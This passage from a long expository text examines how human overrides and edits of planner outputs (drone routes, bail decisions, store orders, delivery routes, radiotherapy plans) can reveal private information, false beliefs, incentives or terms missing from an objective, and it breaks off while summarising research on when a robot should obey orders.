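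The comparison works less well when distrust leads operators to stop reading proposals. If the trusting operator began refusing 30% of proposals unread, the two override rates would become 87% and 31%, and the difference in log-odds would fall by about half. The analyst would then underestimate the weight on exposure. A missing term can cause unread refusals by itself, because operators who see several dangerous routes may begin to dismiss all the planner's proposals. Entries made after operators have had enough practice with the screen, but before they lose patience, show their original objection more clearly.

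Testing whether stakes explain a change in people's choices requires having them judge the same plans with and without consequences. For example, an oncologist could choose between two plans for a patient about to start treatment, then choose between the same plans, disguised, in an exercise some months later. Repeating the exercise would show how often the oncologist's choice changes when neither choice has consequences. If live and exercise choices differ no more often than that, the stakes probably had little influence.

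## Overrides that come from private information, different beliefs or different incentives

Operators who are rested, attentive and well disposed towards the planner may refuse its plans even when the objective leaves nothing out. They may have information the planner lacks, be wrong about what a plan will do, or stand to gain by refusing it. Any of these can lead to steady, deliberate refusals of one kind of plan, just as a term missing from the objective does.

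### Four reasons to refuse plan A

In the drone example, the planner scores plan A at 92 and plan B at 80. An operator might refuse plan A for any of these reasons:

| Cause | Why the operator refuses plan A | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | A storm has closed the short route, and the planner doesn't know | Tell the planner |
| False belief | The operator thinks the storm is still there, but it has passed | Tell the operator |
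| Incentive | The operator gets the blame for a damaged drone but not for a missed task | Change what the operator answers for |
| Missing term | Plan A adds five minutes under enemy fire, which the organisation wants to avoid | Add exposure to the formula |

Suppose the storm is real and the detour raises the flying time from 4 minutes to 12. At 2 points a minute, that cuts plan A's score to 76, below plan B's, so a planner that had data on the storm would propose B without any change to its formula. An operator who wrongly believes there is a storm would make the same calculation and give the same explanation as one who is right. An analyst can tell the two cases apart only by checking the actual weather, which the override log may not record.

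Whether an override reflects a different incentive or a term missing from the objective depends on whose wishes the objective is supposed to represent. A delivery driver who refuses routes that end far from home is serving himself, but his employer may decide that drivers' wishes belong in the objective. Store managers who change the orders a program recommends may be saving themselves work, saving the store money, or both.

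Overrides that come from private information differ from the others in their results. An operator who refuses a plan because of a real storm that the planner doesn't know about gets a better result, by the planner's own measures, than the plan would have. Overrides with other causes usually make that result worse. To use this difference, an analyst has to find out what would have happened without the override.

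### Merchants who kept parts on the shelf

The most direct test of overrides is to ignore some of them at random. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, report such an experiment at a car parts retailer, covering 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. A program flagged products for removal from particular stores, and the firm's merchants could keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the program in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant in the other 85%. The measure of profit included the cost of holding stock.

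Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. But the merchants did better than the program on products in the growth stage of their life cycle, and worse on mature and declining ones.

Private information is a natural explanation for the merchants' success with growing products. Past sales are a poor guide to a product whose sales are still rising, and a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which a certain part wears out. However, a merchant who simply disliked dropping products would show the same pattern, because keeping everything makes money when sales are about to rise and loses money when they are about to fall. An analyst could distinguish these explanations by checking whether, among growing products, the ones merchants chose to keep went on to sell better than the ones they let go.

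The merchants may also have had a reason that the profit on a single product doesn't capture. A slow-selling part can be worth stocking if the customers who come in for it buy other things. Kesavan and Kushwaha repeated their analysis in a way meant to avoid such links, and the results were similar. In that version, the merchants' advantage on each growing product was roughly three times their disadvantage on each of the others. Since they still lost money overall, growing products must have been a small minority. A firm that looked only at the average would have taken away the merchants' discretion over growing products, the only ones where it helped.

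### Judges who overrule a risk score

Courts can't ignore a random share of judges' decisions, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened if they did. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city, in which 62 bail judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. For each defendant, an algorithm supplied risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

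A judge may override because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. Misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) will then rise even if she judges risk perfectly. To remove the effect of leniency, Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 90% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 90% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is merely lenient will match that figure, while one who ranks defendants less accurately than the algorithm will exceed it.

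Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned judges almost at random, so they all saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among those they released is close to the rate for that whole group. For a range of cut-off scores, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

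They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 97%.

There was no detectable difference in how often the better judges and the others overrode the algorithm, so an analyst could not have told the two groups apart from override rates alone. Both groups also released defendants at almost the same rate at each level of risk and gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used.

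The better judges probably differed from the others in their use of private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions from the facts available to the first one. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so whatever else they considered seems to have helped. The other judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones.

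Some of the weaker judges' extra information was misleading. They were less likely than the better judges to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They also reacted to events unrelated to the case. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

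Operators can have real private information that isn't useful. When a drone operator attributes a refusal to something the planner couldn't see, the analyst still has to check whether refusals explained this way are associated with better results.

### Payoffs that the measure leaves out

These comparisons all assume that misconduct is the right measure of a bail decision. In earlier bail research, Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out that judges may care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts. A judge who releases a slightly riskier defendant because he looks after small children may be making a deliberate trade-off. An analyst whose measure omits the children will count her decision as a prediction error, which is the problem of omitted payoffs.

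The same thing happens when an analyst uses the planner's formula to judge the people who override the planner. The formula counts an operator's choice of plan B over plan A as a 12-point mistake, even if avoiding enemy fire is worth more than those points.

Angelova and her co-authors have a good reply for bail decisions. The law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who pursues another aim is not doing the job the law defines. They also checked several other aims that judges might have. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the less accurate judges were probably not trading accuracy for racial fairness. When they divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness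 of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

Checks like these cover only aims that someone has thought of and recorded. For example, none of those groups separates defendants who look after children from those who don't. The legal argument also has no equivalent for most planners. Angelova and her co-authors acknowledge that their comparison would be hard to make in sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims at once. An engineer testing whether an objective is complete faces an even harder problem, because a missing term would itself cause the coded score to drop.

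### Giving the planner the fact

Judges could not pass their extra knowledge to the algorithm, but an operator can often add the missing information to a planner and test whether it explains the override. Suppose the operator who refused plan A marks the storm on the map, and the planner runs again with the same formula. If it now proposes plan B and the operator accepts, the missing fact is enough to explain the refusal. If it still proposes plan A and the operator still refuses, the refusal has at least one other cause.

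Plan B also involves five fewer minutes of enemy fire, so an operator who mentioned the storm but cared more about the guns would accept it too. Acceptance therefore does not show by itself that the storm was the operator's main concern. The analyst needs cases in which the two concerns favour different plans, such as when one route avoids the storm but passes close to a gun.

Some operators will also accept a second proposal just because it is different from the first. To allow for this, the planner can answer a random half of refusals with its runner-up plan, without using the new fact. If operators accept 70 of 100 second proposals that use their fact and 45 of 100 that don't, the fact accounts for about 25 of the 70 acceptances.

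The test cannot show that the fact is true. A planner told about an imaginary storm will avoid it, and the operator will be satisfied. Someone has to check the weather, or compare many such reports with what happened later. The test also fails if the planner cannot represent the information. For example, an operator may have a well-founded feeling that a quiet village is about to become dangerous, but be unable to enter it on a map that only has symbols for storms and guns.

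### A user with the switches reversed

False beliefs affect the objectives people write as well as the plans they refuse. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, start from the idea that a person who writes an objective has certain outcomes in mind and chooses a formula that they believe will make the machine produce them. The machine may not produce those outcomes if the person is wrong about how the world works.

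In their framework, an expectation is a limit on how often the machine should be in some set of states. The user sets the frequency to zero for a state the machine must never enter, and requires a frequency above zero for one it must reach at some point. The formula, or reward function, satisfies the user if every plan the user thinks it could lead to meets all the expectations in the user's own model of the world. It is misspecified if any plan that is best in the machine's model breaks an expectation.

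They prove that for some pairs of models, no reward function can satisfy the user without being misspecified. Their proof is an example in which a machine can press one of two switches and then do nothing more. The left switch leads to an unsafe state and the right switch to a safe one, but the user believes the reverse. The user wants the machine to end up safe, so they will approve only of reward functions that make pressing the left switch the best choice, and all of these lead the machine to the unsafe state. A reward function that led it to press the right switch would get the user what they want, but the user would reject it as a mistake.

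The result depends on what the formula can reward. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's notation, the formula gives points for taking an action in a particular state. The machine takes no action after it reaches an end state, so the formula can only reward pressing one switch or the other. If the user could award a point for arriving in the safe state, the same formula would be right in both models, and a machine with a correct model of the wiring would press the right switch. The theorem shows that in some cases no formula works, but it does not show how common those cases are.

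This is a reason for a planner's designers to write new terms as outcomes. Suppose operators keep refusing routes over the eastern ridge because they believe there are guns on it, when the guns are on the western one. A penalty for flying over the eastern ridge would stop the overrides but send more drones past the guns. A penalty for each minute within range of a gun would express what the operators want, and the planner could apply it to a correct map.

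Someone can therefore be right to object to a plan even when the plan they prefer is flawed. *Goal Alignment* (2024), by the same two researchers, describes a household robot whose owner asks for tea and explains how to make it: fetch the ladder, climb up, and take the good tea leaves from the cupboard. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow the instructions. But if it works out what the owner expects them to produce, it learns that the expected result includes tea made from good leaves, which the original request didn't mention. The expected result also includes a ladder beside the cupboard, so the robot has to ask which of these outcomes matter.

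Mechergui and Sreedharan turn this idea into a procedure for reward functions. A program uses the user's reward function and the user's model to list the states that every best plan visits and the states that no best plan visits. Any state the user wants to reach must be on the first list, and any state they want to avoid must be on the second. The program then searches the true model for a plan that visits every state on the first list and none on the second. If it can't find one, it queries the user about the states that cause the conflict, with questions such as "do I need to avoid s?"

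They tested the procedure on small grid worlds of up to 144 squares, where it needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average. The computer generated the answers from the simulated user's wishes, so the experiment did not test how well people answer such questions. The procedure also needs an accurate description of what the user believes, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find out when an operator has just refused a plan.

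### Showing the consequences and asking again

A first step is to ask an operator who refuses plan A how many minutes of flying it will need. If the operator answers 12 and the planner predicts 4, the disagreement is about the facts. The screen then shows the planner's prediction and its basis, such as a weather report from ten minutes ago, and the operator decides again. An operator who now accepts the plan probably refused it because of the earlier belief. An operator who predicted 4 minutes from the start and still refused must have had another reason.

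If the operator sees the prediction and still refuses, the refusal is ambiguous because the operator may not believe the prediction. To find out who is right, the analyst can compare both sets of predictions with what happens when the planner's routes are flown. But operators refuse the plans on which they and the planner disagree most, so the outcomes of those plans are never observed. Angelova and her co-authors had the same difficulty with detained defendants. The car-parts retailer avoided it by following the program in some stores regardless. An organisation could likewise carry out a random share of refused plans if little can go wrong, or send a single drone to time the route.

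An operator's change of mind can also mislead the analyst. Skitka's students often followed an aid that their own instruments contradicted, and operators may defer to a confident display in the same way. Others may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Asking a random half of operators to decide again without showing them anything new would measure how many change their minds anyway. In a simulator, the analyst can also show some operators a false prediction. If they accept as many plans after false predictions as after true ones, they are deferring to the display, and their answers are little evidence of what they believed.

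The display must also include the right consequences. If it shows only flying time and completed tasks, an operator worried about enemy fire will keep refusing plans, and an analyst may attribute this to stubbornness. Also showing exposure to enemy fire helps distinguish an operator who overestimates it from one who knows the figure and objects to it.

### Refusals that protect the person who decides

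People with accurate beliefs may still reject a plan in order to protect themselves. A bail judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, while few people will hear about a detained defendant who could safely have been released.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found evidence that such pressures matter. It used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in relative terms. Albright argues that the recommendations may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If so, some of the judges' earlier harshness came from a fear of blame, and a researcher would have been wrong to treat it as their real view of the risks.

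A planner's proposals can also protect operators from blame. An operator can blame the planner if a drone crashes on the route it chose, but not if the drone crashes on a route that the operator substituted. This discourages overrides in general, but a rule that holds operators responsible for every lost drone will encourage them to refuse dangerous routes.

To test for this, an organisation can change the incentive and see whether the refusals change. Suppose that on a random half of shifts it promises not to hold operators responsible for drones lost on the planner's routes. If refusals of plans that add exposure fall from 60% to 35% on those shifts, while refusals of other plans stay at 6%, fear of blame explains at least part of the original 60%. The remaining 35% could come from a term missing from the planner's objective, or from operators who did not trust the promise.

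The promise may also change what operators think the organisation wants. Someone who had been protecting the drones for the organisation's sake could reasonably conclude that it does not mind losing them, and stop protecting them. The analyst would see the same fall in refusals and wrongly conclude that the operator had been acting out of self-interest. Explaining on every shift how much a lost drone costs the organisation might help, so that the promise changes only who is held responsible for the loss. Relief from blame can also make people less careful, in which case operators would refuse fewer plans because they read fewer. Records of how long operators viewed each proposal would help to detect this.

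Even a clear result would not settle whether the objective is correct. The organisation presumably punishes people for losing drones because drones are expensive, but the planner's formula contains no cost for losing one. An operator who refuses plan A only to avoid punishment may still reveal a term that the formula should include.

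## Finding a missing term in the pattern of edits

An edit shows how someone wanted a plan to change. When many people change different plans in the same way, most often where a particular consideration matters, the objective may be missing a term for that consideration. The best example comes from supermarkets, where a manager may review a computer's orders for hundreds of products a day.

### How a store's computer orders stock

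An automated ordering system tracks the stock of each product by adding deliveries and subtracting sales. At regular intervals, it compares the stock with a reorder level, which covers expected sales before the next delivery plus a reserve. If the stock is below that level, the system proposes ordering enough whole cases to restore it. Özdemir and Tenhiälä write in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* that such systems are meant to find the best trade-off between keeping products on the shelf and the cost of holding stock. The manager can order more or less than the system proposes, or order on a different day.

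Suppose a shop sells 3 packs of coffee on a quiet day and 9 on a Friday, and keeps 3 in reserve. On Wednesday evening it has 14 packs, enough for Thursday, so the system orders nothing. On Thursday evening it has 11. Friday's sales would leave only 2, so the system orders a case of 12, which arrives on Friday. If a manager edits the plan to order the case on Wednesday, it arrives on Thursday, when staff have time to unpack it. If storing a pack for a day costs half a cent and unpacking the case on a quiet day saves 30 cents of labour, the early order adds 6 cents in storage and the shop gains 24 cents overall. But a formula that includes only the cost of stock counts the edit as a loss of 6 cents.

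Managers at a real supermarket chain consistently made this kind of edit, as van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues found in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010). The chain's system proposed orders that minimised cost as its formula defined it, and managers moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. The researchers used records of orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item–store combinations in five stores, counting a product once for each store that sold it.

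### Which products managers ordered early

The timing alone does not identify a missing term, because managers might have distrusted the system or liked to order on the same day every week. So the researchers next asked which products managers ordered early.

 They used regressions, which estimate how much order advancement changes with one characteristic of a product when the others stay the same. Five characteristics made a statistically significant difference. The table gives a plausible reason why each could matter:

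| Characteristic | Why it could affect early ordering |
|---|---|
| Case size relative to average demand | A case that holds weeks of sales takes up space for longer |
| Net shelf space | If an early case doesn't fit on the shelf, staff have to store the surplus and handle it twice |
| Product variety | More products take longer to sort and stack, but customers can more easily buy a substitute |
| Demand uncertainty | An early case protects against an unexpected rush |
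| Seasonality error | The system may have misjudged how sales vary over time |

The researchers inferred from these results that managers were considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the system ignored. General distrust is a poor explanation, because a manager who distrusted every order would have little reason to treat products differently according to their shelf space.

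Seasonality error is a fault in the system's forecast, not its objective. Including it in the regression helps keep corrections of bad forecasts from looking like evidence of a missing cost.

With this much data, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant. If the 19,417 combinations were independent, a correlation of only 0.014 would pass the usual 5% test, although it would explain just 0.02% of the variation. The combinations are not fully independent, because the same few managers made many of the decisions. The five characteristics are also only indirect signs of the two ignored factors. Shelf space, for example, affects handling costs, but it also limits how much a store can display and sell.

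### A rule that copies the managers

The researchers then used their regression results to build a rule that adjusts the system's orders the way managers tend to. The rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar average number of days' stock.

A rule copied from a manager's past decisions can do better than the manager because people are inconsistent. Bowman proposed this idea, known as management coefficients theory, in a 1963 paper. Suppose the best policy is to move 20 cases from Friday to Wednesday every week. A manager who moves 10 one week and 30 the next is right on average, but leaves staff with too much work on Friday in the first week and on Wednesday in the second. A rule that moves the manager's average of 20 every week avoids both problems.

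The rule also copies any error that managers make consistently. If they move 30 cases on average when 20 would be best, the rule will move 30 too. Its success in evening out the workload is good evidence that the system had neglected handling, but weaker evidence about the extra sales, because a more even workload doesn't show that customers bought more. A further test would be to change the planner and check whether managers then leave its orders alone.

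### Whether managers were saving themselves work

Van Donselaar and colleagues acknowledge that managers may depart from the system's orders because their incentives differ from its objective. A manager who is short of staff on Friday benefits personally from a quieter day. The chain may benefit too, through lower labour costs, so both motives would lead to the same edits.

The stock figures partly address this concern. If an even workload required much more stock, managers might have been making their own week easier at the chain's expense. But the rule achieved a more even workload with about as much stock as the managers held, so the chain could benefit without paying for much extra inventory. This makes the rule attractive even though the managers' motives remain unknown.

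A company can also want early orders for reasons unrelated to store managers' convenience. Ten Hagen (2022), in *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, made early ordering an explicit planning rule for a Dutch retail chain, to even out the work at the distribution centre that supplies its stores. On the chain's data, the rule halved the centre's capacity shortage without causing major problems in the stores.

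An analyst could separate the motives more directly by comparing Fridays when the manager is on duty with Fridays when a deputy is in charge. If managers move work away only from the Fridays they work, they are probably protecting themselves. If they move work away from both equally, they are more likely to be thinking of the store, though they may also be acting out of habit.

### Testing a candidate term in a log

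The same approach works for other planners. The analyst should write down the candidate term before looking at the overrides. The term needs a formula that gives a value for every plan, and a prediction of how people's edits will change that value. For the drones, the formula could be "minutes within two kilometres of a known gun", and the analyst would predict that operators will reduce those minutes. A vaguer term, such as "danger", could be used to explain almost any edit afterwards.

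The analyst then compares override rates for proposals that affect the candidate term with rates for those that don't, using the ratio from the earlier section on override rates. If operators refuse more of the proposals that add exposure, the analyst can check whether the operators' edits reduce it.

This check needs a comparison, because even random edits to a plan with unusually high exposure tend to reduce that exposure. The analyst can generate random edits that lower the plan's score by as much as the operators' edits did. If 85 of 100 operator edits reduce exposure, compared with 60 of 100 random edits, only the difference of 25 suggests that operators were trying to avoid exposure.

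The size of the edits gives a rough weight for the term. If operators will give up 6 points, but not 12, to avoid three minutes of exposure, they value each minute at between 2 and 4 points. If they gave up points without regard to how much exposure they avoided, the candidate term would be a less convincing explanation for the edits.

The pattern should also hold across operators, because a thousand edits by one operator might reflect only that person's preferences. If 11 of 12 operators refuse more of the proposals that add exposure, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a split this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time if there were no real tendency either way. With five stores, as in the supermarket study, even complete agreement would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

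Store managers can differ greatly in how they order stock. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023) finds that at LCBO, a Canadian chain, characteristics such as a store's size, location and level of demand explain less than half of the differences between managers' ordering rules. The researchers estimated how each manager perceived the costs of ordering, holding stock and running out. In their model, removing the managers' personal views of these costs cut average stock from 26.8 to 22.1 days of sales and barely changed how often products ran out. A term fitted to one manager's orders could therefore make the whole chain hold stock that only that manager considers necessary.

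Finally, the candidate term should help predict edits that the analyst did not use to choose it. The analyst fits one model with the term and another without it, then compares their predictions on those edits. Holding out whole operators or later months is best, because if the analyst holds out random proposals, the model has already learned the habits of the people whose edits it is predicting.

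Raw accuracy is a poor measure when people accept most proposals. A common alternative is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model predicts a higher override risk for a randomly chosen overridden proposal than for a randomly chosen accepted one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. If adding exposure raises the AUC on held-out operators from 0.62 to 0.74, the term helps predict their choices in a way the model's existing terms did not.

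### Predictable edits that make things worse

People can make the same mistake predictably, so a candidate term can pass all these tests even if the objective is complete. Özdemir and Tenhiälä found an example in an upmarket European supermarket chain, where managers could change the system's orders for perishable products. Their counts give these rates:

| | No stockout in the past week | Stockout in the past week |
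|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 9,361 | 1,982 |
| Managers ordered less | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| Managers ordered more | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| All edits | 20.7% | 24.2% |

After a product ran out, managers cut orders about 40% more often and increased them about 40% less often, so the total override rate rose only slightly. An analyst might conclude that the objective underestimates the cost of waste for these products.

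Özdemir and Tenhiälä have a different explanation, called censorship bias. If a shop sells its last 8 loaves by noon, the manager may remember that it sold 8 loaves and forget the customers who came in the afternoon. A system that estimates lost sales might forecast demand for 14 loaves and propose an order that seems too large to the manager.

The consequences of these cuts support this explanation. In one model, a recent stockout raised the probability of another by 6.5 percentage points when managers left the order alone, and by 22.2 points when they cut it. In a simulation with data from two more stores, blocking cuts after a stockout prevented some later stockouts and added little to inventory costs, which suggests that the smaller orders didn't save enough money to justify running out more often.

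*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) also attributes managers' edits to bias. In that field experiment, managers often delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not. Van Donselaar and colleagues considered early orders a sign that managers knew something useful. Both interpretations could be right, since they concern different managers, but an analyst who knew only that managers ordered early could not tell which applied. It would help to know whether the early orders relieved a busy day and what happened to stock afterwards.

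### Candidate terms that occur together

Suppose that enemy guns are usually near villages, and operators refuse routes that pass both. They may want to avoid the guns, or they may not want to fly over people's homes. In an invented log of 1,000 proposals, only 40 separate the two explanations:

| | Near a village | Not near a village |
|---|---|---|
| **Near a gun** | 160 of 400 refused (40%) | 8 of 20 refused (40%) |
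| **Not near a gun** | 1 of 20 refused (5%) | 28 of 560 refused (5%) |

Operators refuse 40% of routes near guns whether or not there is a village, so guns are the better explanation. But the evidence comes from two groups of 20, and a few decisions made differently could change that conclusion. If every gun were beside a village, no regression could separate the two terms, and the analyst would have to create the missing cases by moving the guns in a simulator.

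This problem also affects van Donselaar's interpretation. Products with large cases may also have large shelves, and both could affect handling and sales. A regression can estimate the separate effects of case size and shelf size if enough products combine them differently, but it cannot show which of the two ignored factors, handling or sales, a manager had in mind.

### Searching through too many candidates

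An analyst who tests enough candidate terms will find one that appears to work. If 20 irrelevant terms each have a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To reduce this risk, the analyst can set a stricter threshold for each term. With 20 candidates, a threshold of 0.25% keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5%. Alternatively, the analyst can search freely in half of the log, choose one term, and test it once in the other half.

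Choosing among definitions of the same term creates the same risk. In their main analysis, Özdemir and Tenhiälä counted a stockout as "recent" if it had happened within 7 days. In their online supplement, they tried windows from 1 to 14 days. A stockout in the past one or two days did not significantly predict whether managers would cut an order. The researchers suggest that managers knew better than to order less while the stockout was still fresh in their minds. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a new test. They did report all the definitions, so readers can at least judge how much the findings depend on the choice.

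Some of the characteristics from van Donselaar's study appear in this one too, but their effects are not equally consistent. In all five versions of the regression, managers were less likely to cut orders for products with more variety, with coefficients between −0.012 and −0.016. The coefficient for seasonality error ranged from 0.014 to 0.578 and was significant only when the researchers added the two extra stores. An analyst who had seen only that version might have been too confident about seasonality error. These results do not contradict van Donselaar and colleagues, who studied early orders rather than cuts to perishable goods.

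### Delivery routes and terms nobody has measured

All these tests require someone to think of a term and measure it, which is hard when people know things they have never written down. Delivery drivers, for example, often depart from the routes that Amazon's software computes. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), a team at Amazon Web Services, attribute this partly to objectives, such as cost, time and distance, that do not necessarily match what drivers prefer and do. According to Amazon, drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops they can conveniently serve together.

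Some of these are missing facts rather than missing terms. If the planner already minimises time, bad traffic is a missing fact, because the planner would choose another route with the right travel times. Parking could be either. A better time estimate would solve the problem if a driver loses ten minutes looking for a space, but the objective may need a term for safety if the driver has to park dangerously.

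In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge to make use of what drivers know. Contestants had to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit the stops on a route. *Just Passing Through* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun) reports that the challenge offered $175,000 in prizes and attracted 2,285 participants. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 6,112 routes for building models and 3,072 for testing them, all from five US metropolitan areas in 2018.

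The contest is a large test of how well models predict held-out behaviour, but a model could win without identifying any missing term. It might learn that drivers visit one neighbourhood before another without representing the reason, such as a school that blocks the street in the afternoon. If the school closed, the model would keep copying the old order until it had new data.

The data also don't show which routes drivers overrode, because Amazon released the order in which drivers visited the stops but not the order its software had proposed. An analyst can use the travel times to compute a fast route and compare it with the driver's. But if the two differ, the driver may have been following an Amazon plan that differed from the fast route. The analyst could then mistake a term already in Amazon's objective for a missing one.

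The quality ratings help show which drivers' choices are worth copying. Amazon rated each route low, medium or high, using measures related to driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. Suppose an analyst suspects that drivers avoid doubling back. If highly rated routes double back less than poorly rated ones of the same length, avoiding it may serve the company as well as the driver. Otherwise, the avoidance may be only a habit.

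Some candidate terms cannot be tested with these data, which contain no information about parking and give only average travel times, not how traffic changes during the day. Amazon also altered the coordinates of the stops to protect people's privacy, which makes it hard to add parking or road data from other maps. The average route in the training data took 8.1 hours, of which drivers spent 4.5 at the stops. A planner that only minimised driving time would therefore leave out more than half of the working day, including any time that drivers save by parking once and making several deliveries on foot.

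An analyst can still look for signs of an unmeasured term by checking where people agree with each other but not with the model. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of operators will refuse a proposal, but 8 of 10 do. If they decided independently, they probably noticed the same thing. In the Amazon data, the planning zones have permanent labels, so an analyst could look for zones that drivers keep visiting in the same unexpected order. Interviewing drivers or visiting the street might then suggest a term to test on other routes. People may also agree because they share a mistake or follow a supervisor's rule, so agreement alone isn't enough to determine what the objective should contain.

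### Acceptable prostate plans that doctors did not choose

Explicit reasons make a missing term easier to find, as a study of prostate radiotherapy in Heidelberg shows. In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of planning treatment for 22 patients. In the conventional workflow, staff outlined the organs and the target with some help from software, then adjusted the radiation plan by hand. In the automated workflow, software did all of this in about 9 minutes, compared with 87 for the conventional one. Oncologists who had not drawn the targets judged both plans without knowing which was which.

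The oncologists found 19 of the 22 automated plans acceptable (86%), compared with 21 of the conventional ones (95%). But when they chose a plan for treatment, they preferred the conventional one for 11 patients and the automated one for 4, considered the two equivalent for 6, and rejected both for 1. If the oncologists had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

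The override rate would depend on whether the clinic asked doctors if a plan was good enough or which of two plans they preferred. Judging each plan on its own, doctors would have rejected 3 of the 22 automated plans. When they could choose a conventional plan instead, they passed over 11. In all 3 rejected plans, the automated target overlapped a nearby organ, a situation the planning model was not adapted to. Doctors preferred the conventional plans mainly because the automated plans had smaller targets and protected the rectum slightly less well. A log of rejections alone would have shown little of either difference.

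The objections call for different repairs:

| Finding | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The median automated target was 54.2 cm³, against 68.3 cm³ for the conventional one | The software that draws the target, or the images it uses |
| Oncologists rated rectum protection "good" in 73% of automated plans and 91% of conventional ones | The balance between the rectum and other aims |
| The software did not outline parts of the bowel, which lay close to the target in some patients | A missing term |

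The smaller targets show most clearly why looking only at the objective is not enough. Oncologists rated the automated plans' coverage of the target "good" for all 22 patients, compared with 86% for the conventional plans. The software did very well at irradiating the targets it had drawn, but some of those targets may have been too small, and giving coverage more weight in the objective would not correct this.

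The people drawing the conventional targets also had private information, because they could use magnetic resonance images for 10 patients and a specialised PET scan for 5, while the automated software used only the planning CT scan. An analyst could check how much this mattered by looking at the patients who had only the CT scan. If the automated targets were smaller than the conventional ones by the same amount in these patients, the extra images would not explain the difference. Neugebauer and colleagues also caution that smaller targets are not necessarily worse, because doctors differ in how they draw them.

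The pattern of edits suggests that the planner gave rectum protection the wrong weight. The planner was already set to spare the rectum, but its plans fitted the high dose more closely to the target and protected the rectum less well than conventional plans did. For the bowel, the pattern suggests a missing term, because software cannot limit the dose to an organ that nobody has outlined for it.

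Neugebauer and colleagues propose a review process that would separate some of these faults. Doctors would check the outlines first and look at the radiation dose only if the outlines were acceptable. If the outlines were wrong, staff would correct them and rerun the automated planner. If only the dose was wrong, staff would make a new plan by conventional methods. A clinic that recorded the stage at which each plan failed could count objections to the dose separately and look for a missing term among them.

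## Algorithms that test whether any known objective explains the corrections

Some algorithms can look for signs of a missing term without an analyst first proposing one. They search for the weights on the objective's existing features that best explain what people did, then measure how well those weights explain it. If people's corrections are unlikely even under the best weights, the objective may be missing a term.

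The choice between drone plans A and B was a simple case, because no positive weights on the coded features would favour plan B. The algorithms extend this reasoning to cases with too many features and plans to check by eye. They all assume some link between what people want and what they do, because behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors.

### Orders that no weights can explain

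*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can disobey. In each round, a person orders one of several actions and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Each action *a* has a list of features φ(a), and its value to the person is the weighted sum θ·φ(a). The person knows the weights θ, but the robot has to infer them from the orders.

The model assumes that the person is "noisily rational", which means that they order better actions more often but sometimes slip. The probability of ordering action *a* is

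P(a) = e^(θ·φ(a)/β) / Σ e^(θ·φ(a′)/β)

where the sum covers every available action a′. When β is close to zero, the person almost always orders the best action. When β is very large, they order at random.

The robot estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that would have made the person's orders most probable. It follows a first order whenever any weights would make the ordered action the best one. This is because multiplying all of those weights by a large enough number pushes the order's probability above 50%. The most likely weights must then also give it more than 50%, so they rank that action first. The weights could grow forever, so Milli and colleagues cap their size. A robot that combines the order with prior beliefs about the weights might not follow it, because the prior could outweigh the order.

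The robot disobeys a first order if no weights make the action best. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions and two features:

| Action | Features | Score with weights w₁ and w₂ |
|---|---|---|
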